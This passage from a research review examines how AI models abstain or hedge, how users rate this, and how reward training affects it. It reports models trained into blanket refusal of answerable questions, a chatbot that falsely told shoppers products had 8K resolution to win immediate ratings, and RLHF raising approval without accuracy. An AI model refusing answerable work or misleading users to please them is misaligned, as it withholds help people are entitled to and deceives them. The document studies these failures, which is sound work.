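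When abstentions were frequent, giving a reason raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make an occasional abstention more acceptable but can't make up for a system that repeatedly fails to answer. However, participants who saw two abstentions got each of the two reasons once, while those who saw four got each reason twice, in nearly the same words. The second group may have tired of the repeated text more than of the abstentions. An experiment with four different, specific reasons could separate the two effects.

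When the model gave no reason for abstaining, people rated each abstention the same whether abstentions were frequent or rare. These ratings were already so close to 1 that they had little room to fall, so people may still have minded frequent abstentions. More abstentions also lower average satisfaction even if each one gets the same rating. Frequent abstentions without a reason lowered it by about 0.47 points, and rare ones by about 0.25.

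The researchers took their higher rate, 22%, from a test of how often a model refuses harmless requests. A better model could abstain far less often, because it would have fewer errors to avoid. The rate also depends on what people ask, so a chatbot that mostly edits letters might rarely need to abstain. If 5% of replies were abstentions that gave a reason and replaced only wrong answers, average satisfaction would fall by about 0.05 points. This assumes that people would rate them as they rated the rare abstentions in the experiment.

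On Chatbot Arena, length had no clear effect on the win rate of technical refusals, but for ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher. Technical refusals won slightly more often when they were more similar to the user's prompt, by 2.5 percentage points per standard deviation. Pasch interprets this as a benefit of responding to what the user asked. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and a refusal that discusses the topic may also contain some useful information.

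People in other experiments also rated bare refusals worst. Nahar and colleagues report that Wester et al. found brief denials more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than replies that gave more information or redirected the user. Zheng et al. found that people preferred explained refusals to direct ones, but liked full compliance best.

For the engineer's question, these findings suggest that something like "I don't have a reliable figure for coal coke, but a table of fuel heating values should list it" is better than "I'm unable to answer that question." The longer reply names the topic, gives a reason and saves the engineer some effort searching. None of these studies tested that exact combination. The best abstention in Nahar and colleagues' experiment still scored well below a wrong answer, so better wording would have to raise ratings much more than a stock reason did to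 match one.

A developer could also close the gap by making people less satisfied with wrong answers. A conversational style makes this harder. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes experimental work by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". A friendly tone can therefore make a false answer more appealing without making it more useful, and people who rate it immediately are likely to score it higher. Liao and Sundar also found that verification tools can make users more sceptical. If people could easily check answers while rating them, wrong answers would probably score lower, and "I don't know" might look less bad by comparison.

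## Whether people do better with answers that state uncertainty

To learn whether hedges help people make better decisions, researchers have to measure outcomes, such as whether the user ended up with the right answer, rather than rely on ratings. Most of the experiments below compare people who saw hedged answers with people who saw the same answers without the hedges.

### Accuracy with and without words of doubt

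*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. Participants could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine but adapted from real Copilot responses. Four of the eight answers were right.

One group saw only answers without words of doubt. For two other groups, a random half of the answers began with such words, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The fourth group had no AI. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance.

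| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers, 1 to 5 | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Wish to use the AI, 1 to 5 | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |

People were significantly more accurate when the AI expressed doubt in the first person than when it gave plain answers, but they also trusted it less and were less willing to use it. A developer who considered only users' opinions would have rejected the version that helped them most. When the AI expressed doubt impersonally, none of the differences from plain answers was statistically significant.

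The researchers placed the hedges at random, so participants couldn't have used them to tell which answers were wrong. Part of the benefit seems to have come from general caution. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, participants in the first-person group got 44% of the questions right, compared with 33% in the group that saw only plain answers. A hedge on a wrong answer raised this to 52%, but when the AI was right, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 92% to 89%. These breakdowns are exploratory. Participants in the first-person group also reported searching the internet themselves more often after a hedged answer, 34% of the time compared with 23%.

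When an AI is wrong half the time, almost any kind of caution helps. The same hedges would help less, and could do harm, if the AI were usually right.

People also tend to overestimate how accurate language models are. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them. They measured the calibration gap, which is the difference between the two levels of confidence, and the discrimination gap, which is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers. Changing the wording to match the model's confidence narrowed both gaps. The study measured people's beliefs, not their decisions, but it suggests that some of the information users need is already in the model and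 the wording fails to convey it.

### When no answer is better than a wrong one

The participants without AI in Kim and colleagues' study give a rough idea of what happens when a chatbot abstains. They had to find the answers themselves, and 93% of the time they reported using an internet search.

| | Accuracy with no AI | Accuracy with a plain AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI answered correctly | 77.9% | 88.5% |
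| Questions the AI answered incorrectly | 64.7% | 33.0% |

A right answer from the AI raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 31.7. On these figures, a plain answer is better than none only if its chance of being right is above 31.7/(31.7 + 10.6), or about 75%. That happens to be the threshold for a 3-point penalty in the earlier scoring rule, although the only harm counted here is a wrong final answer. Wrong answers lower accuracy because people accept them when they could have found the right ones.

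People without the AI also took about half a minute less per question, so having no AI answer didn't slow them down. They had a search engine, though, and hadn't just tried a chatbot and been disappointed. The threshold would be lower for someone with nowhere else to look.

A wrong answer can also stop people from admitting their own ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Each participant was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also get advice from a language model.

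The advice was almost always wrong because the researchers had picked details that rarely appear in online text and chosen a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of them wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the questions correctly, so the results don't show how much harm a typical chatbot does.

In the fourth experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The shares of wrong answers and the average payments below are calculated from the published figures.

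| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Average payment per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 40% | 32% | – |
| AI available, no payment | 11% | 87% | 2% | – |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 32% | 41% | −0.5 cents |
| AI available, payment | 16% | 76% | 8% | −6.0 cents |

Across the experiments that scored correctness, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when AI was available and there was no payment. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it. So besides filling gaps in people's knowledge, the AI led some people to give wrong answers to questions they would have got right. When advice appeared automatically, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

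Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test reliable advice, and with a reliable AI it would often be sensible to answer instead of declining. They also didn't include an AI that hedged or abstained. Abstention would probably help people keep some of their own doubt and make them less likely to act on an invented answer, but an experiment would have to confirm this.

### Well-placed and badly placed hedges

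Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) compared hedges placed with full knowledge of the right answer to hedges based on a model's own uncertainty.

The study used recordings of a person and an AI solving a puzzle together. The person can see a target pattern of four pieces, and the AI can see 24 pieces, many of them alike. The person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and the AI places one and reports what it did. In the recordings, the person usually couldn't see which piece the AI had chosen, and the AI was right on only about 36% of moves.

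The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people, who imagined they were giving the instructions. For each move, participants chose to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
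| Message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| Message, description and hedges on about half the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| Message, description and hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points |

With only the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Describing the piece helped a great deal, even when the message expressed no doubt, because people could compare the description with what they had asked for. Adding perfectly placed hedges made people about as good at spotting errors as those who could see the board.

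To place hedges without knowing the right answer, the researchers asked the model to divide its belief among the available pieces and added a hedge if the belief was spread widely enough. The next table separates moves with a hedge from those without, and compares each group with the same moves in the description-only version.

| Move | Accepted with description only | Accepted in the version with hedges | Statistical result |
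|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a perfectly placed hedge | 59% | 34% | Significant, p = 0.014 after correction |
| Right, with no hedge because hedges were perfectly placed | 79% | 74% | Not significant |
| Wrong, with a hedge from the AI's own uncertainty | 57% | 41% | Not significant, p = 0.22 |
| Right, with a hedge from the AI's own uncertainty | 87% | 49% | Descriptive only |
| Wrong, with no hedge because the AI seemed certain | 56% | 62% | Descriptive only |

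The fall from 87% to 49% is the most striking result but one of the least certain, because it comes from only 13 moves and the researchers didn't test it separately. Across all right moves, acceptance fell by 18 points, which could also be due to chance (p = 0.09). But people were significantly worse at telling right moves from wrong ones with the AI's own hedges than with perfectly placed hedges.

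The AI's own hedges fell on 42 moves, of which 29 were wrong, a precision of 69%. Hedges placed at random would have had a precision of about 64%, because about 64% of all moves were wrong. On the moves in this study, the AI's stated belief had an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. The experiment therefore compares perfect hedges with nearly uninformative ones. Most models should fall in between, judging by the AUROC values that Yona and her co-authors collected.

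Poelitz and colleagues also tested why the model's uncertainty was a poor guide. When they made the instructions vaguer, the model became less certain, as it should. When they added pieces that resembled the target, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the model's uncertainty hardly changed. It often chose a similar piece instead and was nearly as sure of that one. A hedge based on the model's uncertainty can therefore warn of an unclear instruction, but it will miss many cases where the model mistakes one piece for another.

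Participants judged recordings, so their choices had no effect on the puzzle. Someone in a live exchange might ask more questions. But the effect of placement is consistent with a result from Fregosi, Vicente Holgado and colleagues, who gave 184 people confidence scores for an AI's advice on logic puzzles. Well-calibrated scores improved the accuracy of people's decisions by 20%.

### Scores, highlighted words and general warnings

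If a model's uncertainty is informative, a developer has to decide how to display it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail with 192 participants. They used eight medical questions, four of which the AI answered correctly, a design similar to Kim and colleagues'. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole response, another saw a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red. A control group saw the same responses with no uncertainty information.

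| Display | Participants' accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Confidence in own answer, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 65.7% | 67.4% | 4.25 |
| One score for the response | 61.7% | 65.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 3.96 |
| Highlighted words | 64.8% | 73.0% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and highlighting words significantly increased agreement with the AI. Most words in a fluent response are easy for a model to predict, so they are not highlighted, and readers may take that as reassurance. But a model can assign a high probability to a word that makes the statement false.

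Showing scores for each step reduced checking. The share of questions on which people clicked a link fell from 56% to 32%, and the share on which they searched fell from 34% to 25%. They may have checked more selectively, since they searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. They were about as accurate as the control group but didn't finish any faster, so it isn't clear what they gained.

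Random hedges improved accuracy in Kim and colleagues' study, but these displays, which were based on a real model's uncertainty, did not. One likely reason is that the scores came from GPT-4o mini and Villavicencio and colleagues didn't select them for quality, since an overconfident score can encourage someone to accept an error. The study also put a search tool next to every response, which may have prompted even the control group to check answers, leaving the displays less room to improve accuracy.

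A general warning contains no information about a particular answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested messages about the risks of using language models for health information. The messages significantly lowered trust in the models, but people felt no more able to decide when to rely on them. A developer who attached the same warning to every response might therefore reduce users' trust somewhat without helping them find the errors.

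### Ratings before and after people learn the outcome

In all these experiments, people gave their opinions before they learned which answers were right. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked for ratings both before and after. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people also saw sources, a confidence label or percentage, or wording that expressed high or low confidence. The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right.

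Before the reveal, people rated answers with a high-confidence indicator as slightly more accurate than those with a low-confidence one (3.77 compared with 3.62 out of 5). The type of indicator also had a small but significant effect on trust, which was no longer significant after the reveal (p = 0.115). Trust in right and wrong answers then differed by 1.9 standard deviations, a very large effect, compared with 0.08 before the reveal.

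Confidence indicators may still be useful, because they are meant to help people who don't yet know whether an answer is right, and Warren and colleagues measured opinions rather than decisions. The result shows that an immediate rating can depend on features that hardly matter once people know whether the answer is right.

Trust rose by 0.45 points when people learned that an answer was right and fell by 1.42 when they learned it was wrong. On average, it fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence indicator and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. A confident error may therefore reduce trust in a product more than a hedged error does, but only if the user finds out about it.

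Users often won't find out whether an assistant's answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared helpful, mixed and unhelpful assistants. When participants learned after each conversation whether the advice had been right, they came to rely on the assistants to different degrees. In a second experiment, 128 students received no such feedback, and repeated use did not change how much they relied on any of the assistants.

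*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that participants' confidence in their decisions moved toward the AI's stated confidence and stayed closer to it after they stopped working with the AI. Immediate feedback weakened the effect. A user who never learns the outcome could feel more confident and give higher ratings without becoming more accurate.

### Training on ratings given in hindsight

If a developer trains a model on immediate ratings, the model can learn to make people optimistic instead of well informed. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a way to avoid this. Their chatbot advised shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. They trained it as follows:

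1. A simulated shopper asks the chatbot about the products and decides whether to buy one.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the shopper discovering that a television doesn't have 8K resolution. The result doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed.
3. The simulated shopper compares two such conversations after seeing the results and picks the better one.
4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to produce the kind of advice that won.

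A second chatbot had the same training without step 2, so the simulated shopper judged the conversations before learning how the purchase turned out. The researchers then had 200 people use one chatbot or the other. Participants earned 1 point for buying the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing, and −1 for buying an unsuitable product.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Average points | Buyers who regretted the purchase |
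|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judgments in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly identical, but every measure taken after the outcome favoured the chatbot trained in hindsight by a large and statistically significant margin. People who used the chatbot trained on immediate judgments scored below zero on average, so they would have done better to buy nothing. Their immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had bought, while the ratings from people who used the other chatbot did.

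In one example, a shopper wanted 8K resolution, but none of the three products had it. A model trained on immediate judgments claimed that two of them did, while one trained on hindsight judgments replied that none did. The experiment mostly tests honesty about known facts, because the chatbot could usually see the features. It comes closest to testing admissions of ignorance when the product list didn't specify a feature. Still, it shows that an honest answer need not lower immediate ratings. "None of these has 8K" is disappointing but useful, whereas the bare refusals that Nahar and her co-authors tested gave people nothing they could use.

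Both chatbots learned from simulated rather than human judgments, and a simulation can only include consequences that its model can predict. The consequences of bad medical advice would be harder to simulate than those of buying the wrong television. Liang and colleagues also cite Wen, Zhong and others (2024), who found that RLHF could make people more likely to approve a model's answers without making the answers more likely to be correct.

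### When satisfaction and benefit diverge

A hedge can prevent a bad decision when the answer is wrong but cause one when the answer is right. Suppose it raises the share of good decisions by g points when the answer is wrong and lowers it by l points when the answer is right. The hedge then helps on average if the chance of a wrong answer is greater than l/(l + g). The table applies this formula to the hedges in two of the experiments.

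| Hedge | Loss on right answers | Gain on wrong answers | Helps if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person doubt, Kim and colleagues | 3.0 points | 8.4 points | 26% |
| Impersonal doubt, Kim and colleagues | 11.7 points | 15.2 points | 43% |
| The AI's own hedges, Poelitz and colleagues | 37 points | 15.8 points | 70% |

These thresholds are rough, because they rest on exploratory comparisons and some of the underlying differences could be due to chance. They also leave out the general caution that hedges can create. But the last row helps explain why the AI's own hedges didn't improve decisions in the puzzle. About 70% of those hedges needed to be on wrong moves to break even, and 69% were.

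The calculation treats accepting a wrong move and questioning a right one as equally bad. If accepting a wrong move were three times as bad, the threshold in the last row would fall from 70% to 44%, and even those poorly placed hedges would be worthwhile. A needless question about a puzzle piece wastes a few seconds, but in medicine an unnoticed error could be far worse than an unnecessary check.

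Users' satisfaction is most likely to differ from the benefit they get when the system says a doubtful answer is uncertain and they can't yet tell whether it is right. They may want the system less but make better decisions, as with first-person doubt in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The opposite can happen when a confident answer is wrong, because users are pleased with it and act on it. Once users learn the outcome, their satisfaction matches the benefit much more closely, as it did for the shoppers.

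Hedging can harm both people's decisions and their willingness to use a model when the model is usually right and expresses doubt more or less at random. For example, an AI might be right 90% of the time and begin every answer with "I'm not sure". If people reacted as they did to first-person doubt in Kim and colleagues' experiment, then per 100 questions they would make about 2.7 fewer good decisions when the AI was right and only 0.8 more when it was wrong. They would also be less willing to use it. Hedging only on answers with at least a one-in-four chance of being wrong would avoid most of this loss, but the model would have to be able to identify those answers.

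## What abstention training does to right answers and finished tasks

A model trained to abstain may give fewer right answers, either because it withholds them or because it can no longer produce them. Training studies measure both losses and how much each depends on the training method.

### The early claim of a small cost

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) trained Llama 2 Chat 13B on 8,000 trivia questions. The researchers first had the model answer each question ten times. If at least one answer was right, they treated the question as known and trained the model on a right answer. Otherwise they trained it on an apology for not being able to answer. One version added words such as "I'm not completely sure about this" to answers to known questions, depending on how many of the ten attempts were right. Another used all ten attempts as training examples and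 replaced each wrong one with the apology.

To see whether the models had become less helpful, the researchers asked them for summaries, creative writing and general conversation. Two language models, AUTO-J and GPT-4, rated the responses from 1 to 10.

| Model | AUTO-J rating | GPT-4 rating | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Earlier right answers now withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.56 | 8.62 | 73.7% | – |
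| Trained to add words of doubt | 5.54 | 8.61 | 73.3% | 10.7% |
| Trained on all ten attempts | 5.52 | 8.56 | 68.9% | 15.9% |

Neither rating fell by more than 0.06 points, and Yang and colleagues conclude that honesty reduces helpfulness only slightly. However, no people rated the responses, and "I don't know" is rarely an appropriate answer to a request for a poem. The test is fair evidence that the training did not damage unrelated abilities, but it provides almost no evidence of how users would react to abstentions.

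The accuracy figures also understate the loss. The second trained model withheld 15.9% of its earlier right answers, or about 12 per 100 questions, yet its accuracy fell by less than 5 points. The fall was smaller because the researchers count a response as accurate if it contains the right answer, even with an apology, and because the model got some questions right that it had previously got wrong.

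In one comparison, ordinary fine-tuning caused a model to lose more right answers than abstention training did. On 1,000 questions that the original model had answered correctly, the abstention-trained models scored between 95.9% and 96.8%. A model trained on the correct answers to all 8,000 trivia questions, including those it had no way of knowing, scored 87.7%.

A result in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) suggests a much larger loss of usefulness. One Llama 3.1 model refused to answer 56.77% of the benchmark's questions, which are generated from Wikipedia. The benchmark counts every refusal as a false refusal, because the researchers assume that advanced models have trained on Wikipedia and that an ideal model would therefore answer everything. But models don't retain everything they have read, and many of the refusals may have prevented errors. For example, if the model would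 have answered a fifth of the refused questions correctly, it lost about 11 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 45 wrong ones. The benchmark also tests finished models, so it can't separate the effect of abstention training from everything else a developer did.

### How a reward for abstaining can silence a model

Most recent studies use reinforcement learning with three levels of reward, such as 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the earlier scoring rule with a 1-point penalty, so a model that followed it perfectly would answer whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong. In practice, the training can cause the blanket abstention described earlier. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trace this to how a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares responses:

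1. The model responds to the same question several times.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each response.
3. It divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group.
4. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely, and the others less likely.

The table shows the result of step 2 for three groups of eight responses.

| Group | Average reward | Abstention, relative to average | Right answer, relative to average |
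|---|---|---|---|
| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | −0.875 | +0.875 | – |
| 2 right, 5 wrong, 1 abstention | −0.375 | +0.375 | +1.375 |
| 5 right, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | +0.375 | −0.375 | +0.625 |

Abstaining earns more than the average reward in a group of responses whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. Gao and colleagues found that, early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Every such group makes abstaining more likely, and because the model uses the same parameters for all questions, it can also start abstaining on questions it could answer. Once all the responses in a group are abstentions, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. At the smallest of three batch sizes, Llama 3.1 8B soon abstained on every question.

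Making the reward for abstaining smaller may not help, because step 3 removes the effect of its size. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets the same push whether its reward is 1 point or 0.05 points higher than that of the wrong answers.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that, under certain conditions, the usual penalty for moving away from the original model has little effect on a model that almost never answers, though it ought to pull such a model back toward answering. If P is the probability that the model answers, the push from the reward and the pull from the penalty both contain the factor P(1 − P). That factor is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but about 0.001 when P is 0.001, so a model that almost never answers hardly moves in either direction. Its average reward meanwhile rises toward 0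 because it has stopped losing points, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions, and tracked 500 other questions that the model could usually answer correctly. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. But when they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. Errors on hard questions had therefore trained the model to abstain on easy ones, with very little loss in its ability to answer them.

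A 7-billion-parameter version stopped answering just as quickly but started again about 6,000 steps later, so the collapse isn't always permanent. This was a single run, and the researchers had chosen the training questions to meet the conditions for collapse.

### When the collapse happens

One of those conditions is that answering every question earns less than abstaining on every question. This helps explain the results in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), for which Jha, Mahajan and colleagues trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. They fixed the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining.

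| Reward for abstaining | Granite 2B: right, wrong, abstained | Qwen 4B: right, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right, so answering all of them would earn an average of −0.06 points per question. When the reward for abstaining was 0 or more, Granite could earn more by always abstaining, and it lost most of its right answers. Qwen started at 67.5%, so answering everything would earn it 0.35 points per question, more than any of the rewards for abstaining, and it never had such a loss. A reward that is safe for a strong model or on easy questions can therefore eliminate most right answers when the model is weaker or the questions are harder.

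With a reward of −0.5, Qwen never abstained, but its share of right answers still fell from 67.5% before training to 61% after. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the drop could easily be chance. If it is real, Qwen lost some of the right answers at a reward of 0.3 because of the training in general, not because it abstained.

Training can also fail to teach a model to abstain. On open-ended maths problems, Granite almost never abstained before training, so the algorithm had almost no abstentions to reward. After training with a reward of −0.25, it got 66% of the problems right and still never abstained. Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by first training the model to say "I don't know" on a random 30% of examples. With a reward of −0.5, the model then got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%.

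The researchers say this halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by about ten points, because they compare it with the untrained model. Compared with the version that never abstained, it gave 31 fewer right answers per 100 problems and only 8 fewer wrong ones. Teaching a model to abstain at random is one of the crudest forms of abstention training.

### Rewards that depend on the question

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to reward abstaining only on questions the model seems unable to answer. In their method, KARL, the score for each response depends on the whole group of responses to the same question. If at least one is right, right answers earn 1 point, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 point and wrong answers earn −1.

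This rule alone still made the model too cautious, so the researchers divided the training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. On those questions, a group with only wrong answers and abstentions had no effect on training, and the model could improve its answers before it learned to withhold them. The second stage used the new rule for every question. When all first-stage questions used the simple reward, abstentions disappeared and did not return in the second stage.

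The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a prompt that allows abstaining | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that KARL gave 4 more right answers per 100 questions than the untrained model, and far fewer wrong ones. That should reassure anyone who worries that abstention training will make an existing model worse. But the same kind of training, when aimed only at right answers, added 17.6 per 100, so a developer who chose KARL would give up 13.6 right answers per 100 questions.

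KARL produced 7.8 more right answers than the fixed rewards, but also 5.2 more wrong ones, so the fixed rewards are better if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

Part of the reason is that KARL treats a single right answer as proof that the model knows. If the model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight responses will be right, and KARL will then penalise abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer. This makes the model answer more often than it should wherever errors are harmful.

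Che and colleagues propose a more radical change, in which the model must answer every question during training and also report its confidence. The developer decides later how confident the model must be for users to see the answer. A reported confidence of c earns the model 1 − (Y − c)² points, where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the model earns the most points on average by reporting its true chance of being right.

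That score can reward a model for getting worse. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence earns 0.79 points on average, but one that is right 10% of the time and reports 10% earns 0.91. The researchers therefore add a reward for being right, which must be worth more than 1 point to remove this incentive completely. With a 2-point reward, the small Qwen model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. A separate classifier read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model could reliably state its confidence in words.

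### Abstain-R1 and the choice of baseline

In *Abstain-R1*, abstention training also seems to reduce usefulness in some comparisons but not in others. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, the model earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On an answerable one, it earned 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

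The test combined questions from several datasets, most of them from AbstentionBench.

| Model | Right, answerable | False "I don't know" | Declined, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Before training, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Same training without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

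Abstain-R1 beats the original model on answerable questions and wrongly abstains only slightly more often. But compared with the last row of the table, it gave 10.3 fewer right answers and 9.6 fewer wrong ones per 100 answerable questions. On those questions alone, abstaining is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does slightly more harm than a right answer does good.

The training helps most on unanswerable questions, where the trained model declined 64 more per 100. If a tenth of users' questions were unanswerable and any reply to them other than declining was an error, the break-even penalty for an error would fall from about 1.1 to 0.6. The value of the training therefore depends on how often people ask questions with missing information or false premises, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

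Without the penalty for false abstentions, Abstain-R1 declined 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones. It got only 46.1% of the answerable questions right, which is lower than the original model scored before the extra training. A penalty of −0.5 recovered nearly all the lost accuracy.

### Search agents

A model that has to do several steps of work before it can answer is prone to giving up. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to search Wikipedia for answers that require combining several facts, and tested four ways to teach it to refuse to answer when it lacked evidence.

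The first was to include refusals among the examples that the model imitates in supervised fine-tuning. When refusals made up 30% of the examples, accuracy fell from 53.0% to 50.5%, and the model refused 10.7% of the questions.

The second was to mix unanswerable questions into the data for reinforcement learning. Without any, a model that had skipped supervised fine-tuning got 47.2% of the test questions right. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, it got 30.5% right and refused 52.2%. But when a model was first trained on 5,000 examples of successful searches, the same mixture raised its accuracy slightly, from 54.4% to 55.7%, and it still refused only 1.8% of the questions.

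The third, a fixed reward for refusing, was also unreliable. Wrong answers earned 0, and a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led the untrained model to refuse 99.9% of questions. This would be expected if GRPO cancels out the size of the reward.

The fourth method, AWA-RL, adapts the reward to each question. The researchers first estimate p, the share of attempts in which an ordinary version of the model answers the question correctly. The basic reward for refusing is then:

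reward for refusing = 1 − p^γ

The researchers treat any p below 0.05 as 0.05. A setting γ, which they call the courage factor, controls how readily the model refuses. At γ = 0.2, refusing earns about 0.45 points on a question the model gets right 5% of the time and about 0.02 on one it gets right 90% of the time. An attempt earns p points on average, so attempting earns more than refusing when p is above roughly 0.24. The reward is also adjusted during training, falling when the model refuses more often than expected and rising when it refuses less often.

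| Training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no reward for refusing | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% |
| From scratch, AWA-RL | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
| After search examples, no reward for refusing | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| After search examples, fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| After search examples, AWA-RL | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

The methods in the last two rows leave almost the same number of wrong answers, but the fixed reward reduced right answers by 6.4 per 100 questions and AWA-RL by only 2.3. The difference is a fair estimate of how many right answers a crude method loses unnecessarily, though it may be partly luck, since raising γ from 0.2 to 0.25 lowered AWA-RL's accuracy by two points.

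The next table applies the break-even formula to the training studies, assuming no penalty for abstaining. Each row compares a model with one trained similarly but without an incentive to abstain. All counts are per 100 questions.

| Training | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Break-even penalty for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-R1, answerable questions only | 10.3 | 9.6 | 1.1 |
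| Fixed rewards, Gao and colleagues | 21.4 | 32.2 | 0.66 |
| KARL | 13.6 | 27.0 | 0.50 |
| Search agent, 30% unanswerable questions, from scratch | 16.7 | 35.0 | 0.48 |
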